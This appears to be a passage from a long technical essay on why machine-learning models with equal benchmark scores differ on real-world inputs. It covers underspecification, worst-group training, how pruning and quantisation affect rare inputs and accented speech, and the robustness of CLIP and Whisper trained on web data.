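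D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as a simple example. In the standard model, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Two invented pairs of values, β = 0.4 with D = 10 and β = 1.3 with D = 1, both give a growth rate of 0.3. They fit the early case numbers equally well, so a program that fits only those numbers may return either pair. Yet with the first pair, the model predicts that 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, 3%.

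Researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated versions.

The effect was much smaller on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual positions. The copies' average accuracy on it was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about twice the spread on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Choosing the best seed would recover very little of the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet. The seed had more influence on which photographs a network got wrong than on how many. Two copies gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared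 with 25% of the matching ImageNet ones, partly because networks that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

The seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to score how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the benchmark. Each version then scored how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions, the difference between the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

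Models that differ in more than their random seed can also score about the same on clean inputs but differently on messy ones. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models sort requests by what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they did for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Writing everything in lower case made no measurable difference to the stronger models. The test used 500 requests and a single set of random typos, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

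If underspecification leaves many models tied on a benchmark, some of them may handle inputs from people better than others. Developers can look for those models by adding a second test, and choosing one would not lower the benchmark score.

### Minimising the error of the worst group

Developers can also change what they minimise. If the training examples fall into m groups, the ordinary average error is

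(n₁/n) × L₁ + (n₂/n) × L₂ + … + (nₘ/n) × Lₘ

where L₁ is the average loss on the first group, n₁ is the number of examples in it and n is the total. A group with few examples hardly affects the sum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead trained networks to minimise

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

which is the average loss on whichever group is doing worst. The size of a group no longer matters in this formula.

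One of their three tasks was to tell water birds from land birds. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and placed them on backgrounds of water or land, usually the matching one. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land, so a network could get all 56 wrong and add only 1.2 percentage points to its average error. In the second task, networks identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. The third used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, grouped by the correct answer and by whether they contained a negative word such as "never".

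| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Hair colour, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs, full training | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Birds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
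| Sentence pairs, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After full training, the new formula made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to get at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, so the values of both formulas were close to zero, leaving little to minimise. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups. The new formula worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or, in the two image tasks, penalised large weights heavily, which both keep a network from fitting every training example.

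Under those limits, ordinary training kept average accuracy high but did poorly on the rare group. In the bird task, the network that stopped early correctly classified 93.8% of new pictures on average, but only 6.7% of those in the worst group. It got only 7.1% of that group's training pictures right, so it had not learned even those. Worst-group training raised accuracy on the group to 86.0% and lowered the average by less than a percentage point.

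Worst-group training needs a group label on every training example, so somebody has to know beforehand which features matter, such as the background of an image, and record them. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people mumble, misspell or frame a photograph, and the method does not protect groups missing from the list.

### Three ways to shrink a model

Engineers compress a model so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. Compression can also limit what the model retains, so accuracy might again drop first on rare inputs.

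Pruning removes weights. In a common version, a program sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, then continues training so that the others can adjust. It repeats this until it has removed the required share, such as half or 90%. A weight of zero adds nothing to the output, so suitable software can skip it. Engineers can also remove whole layers.

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the simplest method, for storage in N bits:

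Δ = largest weight, ignoring its sign / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored number = weight / Δ, rounded to the nearest whole number

When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored numbers by Δ to get approximate weights back. With four bits, the weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04 give a Δ of 0.1. The program stores them as 7, −3 and 0, and they come back as 0.70, −0.30 and 0, so the smallest weight becomes zero. With eight bits, the smallest weight would come back as about 0.039. One very large weight makes Δ too coarse for the others, so engineers often give each group of 128 weights its own Δ. Eight-bit weights take half the memory of the usual 16-bit weights, and four-bit weights take about a quarter.

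Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. Engineers run the teacher on a collection of inputs and record its outputs, often including the probability it assigned to each possible answer, then train the student to reproduce those outputs. The student is trained only on the inputs in that collection, so a narrow collection can limit it, just as in ordinary training.

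After compressing a model, engineers usually check that its benchmark score has barely changed. Suppose compression lowers accuracy by ten points on unusual inputs and doesn't affect the rest. If unusual inputs make up 2% of the test, the benchmark score falls by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. On a test of 10,000 items that is 20 more errors, which most engineers would accept for a model a quarter of the size. If unusual inputs make up 30% of real use, accuracy there falls by 0.30 × 10 = 3 points, and by the full ten for someone whose inputs are all unusual. Similarly, Dragon's frame skipping in the 1990s did little harm on read speech but a good deal on telephone calls.

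### What pruned image networks lose

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such hidden losses in ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and checked whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 categories changed more or less than overall accuracy did.

| | Overall accuracy | Categories with a significantly different change |
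|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 76.5% | 119 |

At the significance level used, chance alone would flag about 50 categories, so the result for quantisation is fairly weak, unlike the result for heavy pruning. Some of the flagged categories did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

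Hooker and colleagues then picked out the photographs on which the most common answer changed after pruning. With 90% of the weights removed, these made up about a tenth of the test set. Even an unpruned network got only 40% of them right. In a study, 85 people judged that 59% of these photographs showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. They also judged that 44% required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

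The participants thought the official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected photographs and 9% of the rest. A changed answer on a mislabelled photograph doesn't harm users, so the benchmark somewhat overstates the damage from those changes. Changed answers on photographs of several objects do affect users, because people often take such photographs.

Pruning also lowered accuracy more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. Removing 90% of a network's weights lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by about 5% of its original value. The loss was 8% on brightened photographs and 40% on photographs with one type of speckled noise.

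How much pruning reduces accuracy on unusual inputs depends on the method. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories. They also tested them on a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow. Gradual pruning by weight size, the method Hooker and colleagues had used, again reduced accuracy on the damaged pictures, and so did pruning once at the end of training. But two other families of methods matched or improved on the uncompressed networks' accuracy on those pictures.

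In one of these families, engineers train the network, prune it, return to an earlier stage of training and train it again, repeating the cycle several times. This modestly improved accuracy on both clean and damaged pictures. In the other family, they start with a large random network and, without training its weights, search for those whose removal makes the answers better. These networks gained most on damaged pictures, even when they were slightly worse on clean ones.

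So a smaller network need not be more fragile. However, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested networks on curated pictures with artificial damage, and Taori's group had found that robustness to such damage was only weakly related to robustness on new photographs. It is therefore uncertain whether these methods would protect accuracy on the photographs people take for themselves.

### Quantised language models and human raters

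Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared quantised LLMs with the originals in up to 23 languages. They used automatic tests such as multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and translation. They also showed raters a prompt with two answers, one from the original model and one from a quantised version, and asked which was better. The harder of their two prompt sets had 150 prompts that were meant to be more demanding than public benchmarks.

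For the largest model, with 103 billion weights stored in four bits each, the automatic tests gave an average loss of 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French. The human raters' figures were 16.0% and 16.6%. These percentages measure different things, however. The automatic figure is the relative fall in a test score, while the human figure is

(share of comparisons won by the quantised model − 50) / 50

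with the share in per cent. A loss of 16% therefore means that raters preferred the quantised model's answer 42% of the time instead of the 50% one would expect from two equal models. Its answers may have been only slightly worse each time, and the figure gives no rate of wrong answers.

With 150 prompts, a share of 42% is also at the edge of what chance could produce. Spanish and Korean raters reported much smaller losses of 4.6%, and Japanese raters slightly preferred the four-bit model on the easier set of prompts. The average loss over the four languages is steadier, at 10.5%, which means the four-bit model won about 45% of comparisons. This supports the conclusion that people notice a loss that automatic tests largely miss, but it doesn't show that the loss is ten times as large. The prompts were also curated, since translators had prepared them from English originals.

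Automatic tests detected some of the harm. In languages other than English, four-bit storage lowered a 35-billion-weight model's mathematics score from 49.8% to 43.3%, but the 103-billion-weight model's score fell only from 70.6% to 68.6%. Scores usually fell more in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. Eight-bit storage did almost no harm and in one case slightly improved the results. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that another method did not hurt other languages more than English in a 70-billion-weight model, but this test used no human raters, so it could have missed the kind of loss that Cohere's raters noticed.

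### Typos, slang and conversation

Tests of quantised models on informal text have been fairly reassuring. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with five quantised versions on prompts with added typos, emojis and slang such as "lol". The quantised models performed close to the original, and some indicated more reliably how likely their answers were to be right. But the test only roughly imitates informal writing, because a program inserted the slang and emojis at random, whereas people put them where they mean something.

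Using a smaller model may be riskier than quantising a large one. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) took questions that each model could answer and added typos to as many as 16 words or word fragments. All the models lost accuracy, but the larger ones lost less.

Ordinary requests also tend to be worded unclearly. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) tested an eight-billion-weight model stored at eight, four, three and two bits per weight, and found worse results when non-experts phrased the instructions than when experts did. This difference is an effect of the wording. To blame quantisation, one would have to show that the difference grows as the number of bits falls.

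*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) had three people judge how well models played a client in a counselling chat, and the four-bit models did about as well as the others. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long conversation. *SemKV* (2026) tested quantising the stored context, the intermediate results a model keeps to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. Storing these in a little over two bits each caused a small but statistically significant loss over several turns. The loss was concentrated in the task that depended most on the model's earlier answers, which suggests that slightly worse answers early on led to worse ones later.

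### Accented speech after compression

Speech tests from 2026 found larger effects. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper and measured the word error rate (WER) for different groups of speakers. One of their datasets, Fair-Speech, contains recordings of 593 people reading commands for a voice assistant, so the voices vary but the style of speaking does not.

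Pruning half of the weights from the largest Whisper model raised the word error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, who already had the lowest rate. This more than doubled the gap between the two groups. If each error takes five seconds to correct, a minute of a Black speaker's speech would take 30 seconds longer to correct than a minute of an Asian speaker's before pruning, and 64 seconds longer after it. The differences between groups remained when the researchers adjusted for background noise.

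The choice of calibration recordings may have contributed. The pruning method, Wanda, ranks weights partly by how active their inputs are on a small sample of data, here 128 audiobook recordings from the clean part of LibriSpeech. Which weights were removed therefore depended partly on how the recogniser processed clear, read speech. Calibrating on a wider range of voices would show how much this matters.

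In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed whole layers from a speech recogniser that joins part of Whisper to an LLM. After each removal, they retrained the small component that connects the two.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
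| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% |

An engineer who looked only at the total would have thought that removing two layers improved the recogniser, but it made the recogniser worse for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate. As in the worked example, the total hid the loss, even though Black speakers supplied about 30% of the recordings, because gains for other groups offset it.

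Removing eight layers widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. But the error rate roughly doubled for both groups, so Black speakers were no further behind in relative terms. On Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

Four-bit quantisation mainly harmed the smallest Whisper model, the one most likely to run on a phone. On Common Voice, Ginjala and colleagues found that one four-bit method raised its WER by 5 to 13 points, least for Canadian accents and most for African ones. The model also produced more transcripts that repeated a phrase many times or were several times the right length. Among English speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, the number of such transcripts rose from 3 (4.5% of recordings) to 20 (30%). In the largest model, the same method caused no significant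 increase in these failures for any accent.

Distillation did better than the other two methods. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was narrower in the student than in its teacher in 21 of 27 comparisons, and most of the exceptions involved a single pair of models. However, the gap can narrow even when results get worse for both groups. In one quantised model, the error rates for African and Canadian accents both rose by nearly three points, but the ratio between them fell because the Canadian rate was lower to begin with.

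The risk is therefore greatest when engineers prune heavily or store a small model in four bits or fewer, and when the task is already hard for the model. Eight-bit storage seldom does much harm. Model size alone does not reliably predict the harm, because pruning widened the relative gap between groups most in the largest Whisper model, while four-bit storage did the most damage in the smallest.

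Compression changed the size of the gaps between groups more than it changed the models' ranking. When Ginjala and colleagues ranked models by the ratio between their worst and best groups, quantisation left the order unchanged in 11 of 12 comparisons. A buyer can therefore use tests of the uncompressed models to choose the one with the smallest relative gap. The buyer still has to test the compressed version that will run on the device to find out how many errors it makes for a particular group of speakers.

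## Training on uncurated web data, 2021–2026

By 2020, Taori's group had found that only larger and more varied training data helped image networks on several sets of new pictures, and Facebook's speech recogniser had similarly done best when it trained on five collections at once. But labelled data was expensive because workers had to sort the pictures or type the transcripts. The web already held huge numbers of captioned pictures and a great deal of transcribed audio, which people had posted for other people. OpenAI trained an image model and then a speech recogniser on such pairs. It tested both on benchmarks without training them on the benchmarks' own examples, which is called zero-shot testing.

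"Uncurated" describes the pictures and audio better than the text that came with them. OpenAI searched and filtered the data by its captions and transcripts, but nobody voted on whether a picture was clear or a speaker was easy to follow.

### How CLIP learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the image model CLIP. They drew up about 500,000 search terms, mostly words and phrases common in English Wikipedia, and collected pictures from the public web whose accompanying text contained one of them. They took at most 20,000 pictures per term, to keep popular subjects from crowding out the rest, and ended up with 400 million pairs of picture and text. A picture of a half-hidden kettle could be included if its caption mentioned a kettle.

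CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list is similar to its own caption's list and unlike those of other captions. The program works through the collection in batches of 32,768 pairs and compares every picture in a batch with every caption in it. The loss for picture i is

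−ln( e^s(i,i) / (e^s(i,1) + e^s(i,2) + … + e^s(i,N)) )

where N is the number of pairs in the batch and s(i,j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scaling factor. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right caption. In an invented batch of three, a picture might score 4 with its own caption and 1 with each of the others. The right caption's share is then 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7) = 91%, and the loss is 0.09. If all three captions scored the same, the loss would be 1.10. The program also computes the loss the other way round, from each caption to all the pictures, and averages the two.

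Training therefore still minimises an average error, as it did for the networks that relied on shortcuts. The main change was in the examples.

A user can sort photographs into categories with CLIP by giving it a phrase naming each category, such as "a photo of a kettle". CLIP converts each phrase and photograph into a list of numbers, then picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This requires no labelled photographs from the benchmark.

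### Equal accuracy on ImageNet

In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared the model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on ImageNet's own test.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected the same way) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at assigned angles) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
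| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier networks predicts that a network scoring 76.2% on ImageNet will score 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line. CLIP is 5.7 points above it, and this gap is called effective robustness. A year earlier, the best of the accurate networks trained with extra data was about two points above the line.

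The difference on ObjectNet is far larger, almost 40 points. The ObjectNet score covers only the categories it shares with ImageNet, so 72.3% on ObjectNet is not quite comparable with 76.2% on ImageNet, but the two models' ObjectNet scores can be compared because both were tested on the same pictures. These scores date from 2021 and don't show how newer models do on people's own photographs.

OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by training on the benchmark's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven other sets of pictures did not improve. A developer who judged the change by ImageNet would have seen a large gain, but users with other kinds of photographs would not have noticed it.

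### Whether the pictures or the captions made the difference

CLIP differed from ImageNet networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which differences affected its robustness. CLIP's developers had already found that the network's size and design did not. The remaining possible causes were the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the method of matching pictures to captions.

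Earlier experiments had largely ruled out the number of training pictures as the sole cause, since networks trained on random fractions of a collection stay on the same line. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a caption and a label. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures from the original pages. For 94% of these, the text contained the name of the category. They trained one network on the pictures and captions by CLIP's method, and a second of the same design on the pictures and ImageNet's labels. The network trained on captions stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet networks, so captions and CLIP's method did not produce the extra robustness when used with ImageNet's pictures.

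They also tested training on web pictures without the full captions. They searched the captions in YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures, for the names of ImageNet categories, kept those names as labels and discarded the rest of the text. A network trained first on the pictures alone and then with these crude labels was about as accurate as one trained by CLIP's method.

Fang and colleagues concluded that more varied training pictures were the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other differences contributed little or nothing. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers train on varied pictures that nobody had labelled. The experiments compare whole collections, so they do not identify which property of web pictures helps. It could be the lack of a vote on which pictures to include, the wider range of subjects or something else.

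Filtering pictures by their captions didn't help either, because the cleaner text did not make up for the lost pictures. When Fang and colleagues kept only the ImageNet pictures with English text, the collection shrank from 464,000 to 367,000 pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.5% to 26.5%.

### How Whisper learns from transcripts

Radford, Kim and colleagues used a similar approach to train the speech recogniser Whisper (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They gathered 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web, about 700 times as much as LibriSpeech. Of this, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired speech in other languages with an English translation.

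Whisper's developers wanted varied audio but not varied transcript quality, so most of their filtering targeted the text. Many web transcripts come from other speech recognisers, and training on these would have taught Whisper to imitate their output. The developers removed transcripts that showed signs of being machine-generated, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also removed near-duplicates and used a program to check that the audio and text were in the same language.

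After training a first version of Whisper, its developers ranked the sources of training audio by size and by the model's error rate, and inspected the large, error-prone ones by hand. They were looking for bad transcripts, such as ones that covered only part of the speech, so speech that was hard to recognise but accurately transcribed should have stayed in the training data. LibriSpeech's makers, by contrast, had used a recogniser's errors to sort speakers.

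The filters for Whisper's training data made mistakes. The data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech that the program had mistaken for Welsh, paired with English captions. Whisper was much worse at translating Welsh than 9,000 hours of training data would suggest.

For training, the researchers cut the audio into 30-second pieces, including some with no speech. The network receives a description of the sound at 10-millisecond intervals. It learns to use this and the text so far to predict the next word or part of a word in the transcript. Early versions tended to add made-up speaker names, because web transcripts often include speakers' names. Brief further training on transcripts without these names stopped this.

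### Equal error rates on LibriSpeech

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech recogniser, that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech. They chose this version because it had the same word error rate as Whisper on the clean half of LibriSpeech. Whisper had not trained on the training data from any of the test collections.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
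|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean half | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (calls between strangers) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome (calls to friends and relatives) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 collections other than the clean half | 29.3% | 12.8% |

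Whisper made less than half as many errors on average, which a buyer could not have predicted from the LibriSpeech score. Network size alone does not explain the advantage. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest. Its word error rate on clean audiobooks was 6.7%, but on the other collections it roughly matched the best recogniser trained on LibriSpeech.

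The scoring may have favoured Whisper a little. Before counting errors, Radford and colleagues ran all the transcripts through a program that removes harmless differences in style. They developed it by looking at cases where the word error rate penalised Whisper unfairly, and they warn that it may suit Whisper's style best. Any such advantage is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Training on the same kind of speech that a system will transcribe still had an advantage over training on the web. In 2020 Facebook's network, trained on telephone calls, had a word error rate of 6.9% on Switchboard, about half of Whisper's 13.8%, though the two teams scored their transcripts differently. A company with thousands of hours of its own recordings might therefore do better by training on them than by using Whisper, whose advantage is greatest for users whose speech nobody has collected.

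Radford and colleagues also used zero-shot testing to explain why earlier recognisers could beat people on LibriSpeech but do much worse than people elsewhere. Those recognisers had trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech, so they were tested on familiar kinds of recordings, while the human score measured how well people transcribed unfamiliar ones. Whisper was tested without training on LibriSpeech, much as people are. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers working without computer assistance were less than one percentage point better than Whisper.

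More audio of the same kind eventually stopped helping much in English. A medium-sized Whisper model trained on about 3,400 hours of audio across all languages had an average WER of 30.5% on twelve English test sets. The average fell to 14.4% with 13,600 hours and to 10.9% with 54,500 hours. Using the full training set, which was twelve times larger still, lowered it by only one more percentage point. In other languages, that last increase lowered the average from 36.4% to 29.2%.

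### Slips of the tongue and whispering

Later tests examined unscripted English speech. In *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025) tested WhisperX, a tool that runs Whisper on long recordings, on 5,300 slips of the tongue that linguists had marked in podcasts. In one, a speaker said "username" when he meant "password". The researchers counted a transcript as accurate if it contained either the word the speaker said or the word the speaker meant.

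By this measure, WhisperX was right on 83% of slips in which a speaker mispronounced a word and 74% of those in which they said a different word. It gave the intended word for 81% of the mispronunciations. For wrong words, it gave the intended word in 43% of cases and the spoken one in 31%. Surprisingly, it did better when the speaker broke off the wrong word partway, perhaps because half a word is weaker evidence, so context has more influence.

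These percentages have no baseline, because Alderete and colleagues lacked transcripts of the ordinary speech around the slips. The program that sorted the results was about 85% accurate in a final check. Slips can explain only a small part of the gap between read and spontaneous speech. People make one or two slips a minute, or per 150 words or so. If a fifth or a quarter of them are transcribed wrongly, that adds only about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to WER, not counting any errors they cause in neighbouring words.

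The software around a recogniser can do more harm. Many applications first run a small program that detects speech, then drop the rest of the audio so the recogniser does not have to process silence. Mansoor and colleagues tested Whisper with and without such a filter on the paired normal and whispered readings on which Zoom's and OpenAI's recognisers had performed differently.

| | Normal voice | Whispered |
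|---|---|---|
| Whisper, all audio | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Whisper, audio judged silent dropped | 1.0% | 42.9% |

The filtered version did slightly better on normal speech but lost 39% of the words in whispered speech, mostly because the filter misclassified them as silence. The two versions were separate installations and may have differed in other ways, but a similar test on the researchers' own recordings gave similar results. Training on a broader range of audio cannot help with words that the filter removes before they reach the model.

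Background talk was difficult for all eleven recognisers. Mansoor and colleagues tested them on recordings of audiobook sentences that other researchers had played through a loudspeaker in a room where several people were talking. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the recognisers left words out. The speech itself was as tidy as LibriSpeech's. No people transcribed these recordings for comparison, so some words may have been unintelligible to any listener.

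### Inputs missing from the web data

The CLIP and Whisper results may be evidence that wide enough coverage in the training data closes the gap, but they are also consistent with the gap remaining on whatever kinds of input the data still lacks.

CLIP's score on handwriting supports the second view. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported in 2021 that CLIP read 88% of MNIST's digits correctly. Its error rate was about fifteen times that of the 1990s network that Yadav and Bottou trained, and higher than that of a very simple classifier that uses only the pixels. CLIP had trouble with these digits, which Census Bureau staff had copied neatly into boxes, even though it recognised most kettles lying on their sides in a bathroom. The researchers searched CLIP's training pictures and found almost none that resembled MNIST's digits.

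The number of hours of training audio in a language largely predicts Whisper's speech recognition errors in that language. Radford and colleagues found that the word error rate halves for every sixteenfold increase in hours, so a language with 1/256 of another's audio would have about four times its error rate. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their training hours would predict, which may reflect their scripts or their distance from the European languages that dominate the training data.

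Bambara, one of the main languages of Mali, was not in Whisper's training data. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on an hour of one man reading the Malian constitution in a studio. All five Whisper models had a word error rate (WER) above 100%, and some produced output in Arabic script. The lowest WER, 46.8%, came from a model trained specifically for Bambara. Two of Meta's multilingual models, whose training data included some Bambara, had WERs of 61% and 63%. The speech was carefully read and had almost no background noise, so unclear speech and poor recording cannot explain the errors.

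Whisper does little better on Pashto, which has 60 to 80 million speakers. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) found that no Whisper model produced more than 0.8% of its transcripts in Pashto script, even when the language was specified as Pashto. The larger models wrote mostly in Arabic, Dari or Urdu script. Three multilingual models from other developers used the right script at least 93% of the time and had word error rates of 44% to 48% on the same read-aloud sentences.

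Pashto speakers who use a specialised model may still be misled by its published score. One such model had a published word error rate (WER) of 14% on sentences from Common Voice. Rahman measured 35% on a later release of Common Voice and 59% on another collection. A second model, trained on that other collection, had a published WER of 13.96%, but he measured a WER of 35.4% and a character error rate of 13.8%. He suspects that its developers mislabelled the character error rate as WER.

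A speech recognition product can also list a language and still transcribe many of its speakers poorly. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven recognisers in their default settings on 20 clips of Emirati Arabic and measured word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8%. All eleven had trouble with 14 of the clips, so switching to another product would not have helped with those. Some of the counted errors may only be differences in spelling from the reference transcripts, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

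### Telephone conversations across India

The largest of these newer tests is a benchmark of telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) recruited 36,691 speakers from nearly every part of the country and recorded 536 hours of unscripted conversation between pairs of people. The researchers paid the speakers, gave them topics to discuss, discarded the recordings with the poorest sound, and favoured passages with rare words. The recordings are closer to everyday speech than audiobooks are, but they still differ from ordinary personal calls.

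The table gives the word error rate for four of the 14 recognisers. Hindi has the most speakers. Bhojpuri and Maithili are spoken in the north, largely in Bihar.

| | Hindi | Tamil | Malayalam | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.9% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 15.7% | 21.7% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| Indic Conformer | 8.2% | 19.9% | 26.0% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
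| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 64.2% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

Sarvam Audio, from an Indian company, was best in 13 of the 15 languages by the researchers' count, but it made four to five times as many errors in Bhojpuri and Maithili as in Hindi. Some of the highest error rates in the benchmark come from recognisers identifying the wrong language or producing text that nobody spoke, rather than from mishearing words. Averaged over the four recognisers that support every language, the word error rate ranged from about 4% in a northern district to 44% in a district in Kerala. The differences between men and women and between income groups were small by comparison.

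These figures do not include human error rates, so they do not show how much harder some of the speech was. Hindi and Bhojpuri are closely related, and training data is the most likely explanation for most of the difference between them, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

Scoring was a problem too. People in India mix many English words into their speech, and these often have no fixed spelling in an Indian script. A score against a single transcript counts a correctly heard word as an error if the recogniser spells it another way. Bhogale and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable alternatives for each stretch of speech, with an LLM's help, and made half-finished words optional. They found that a single transcript exaggerated errors and that the ranking was more stable when they allowed the alternatives. (Bambara has a related problem. One recogniser wrote some compound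 words as two, which gave a passage a WER of 85.7% although only 5.9% of its characters were wrong.)

The reference transcripts may still favour one of the speech recognisers being tested, Indic Conformer. Machines produced the first drafts, which native speakers then corrected and checked six times. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, the drafts came from a version of Indic Conformer. In those four languages, Indic Conformer is within 1.6 points of Sarvam Audio or ahead of it, while in the other eleven it is at least 3.2 points behind. The checkers may have left some of Indic Conformer's wording uncorrected, or the researchers may have chosen it for those four languages because it was already good at them.

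Bhogale and colleagues also report that speech recognisers with good scores on FLEURS, a public collection of read sentences, often did much worse on their conversations. They attribute this to developers tuning their systems to a public test. The change from reading to conversation could also explain the gap, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

The results for Bambara and India fit both readings of the web-trained models. Where developers added data in a language, errors fell, sometimes steeply, so these gaps are not permanent. But error rates tend to be highest for people whose speech is scarce on the web, and adding more of the same web data will help them little. Collecting speech by language may not be enough either. For Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, the best recognisers had a WER of about 17% overall, but the WER was 55% to 65% for speakers living in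 Tamil Nadu, in the far south.

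## Real requests to chatbots and coding agents, 2023–2026

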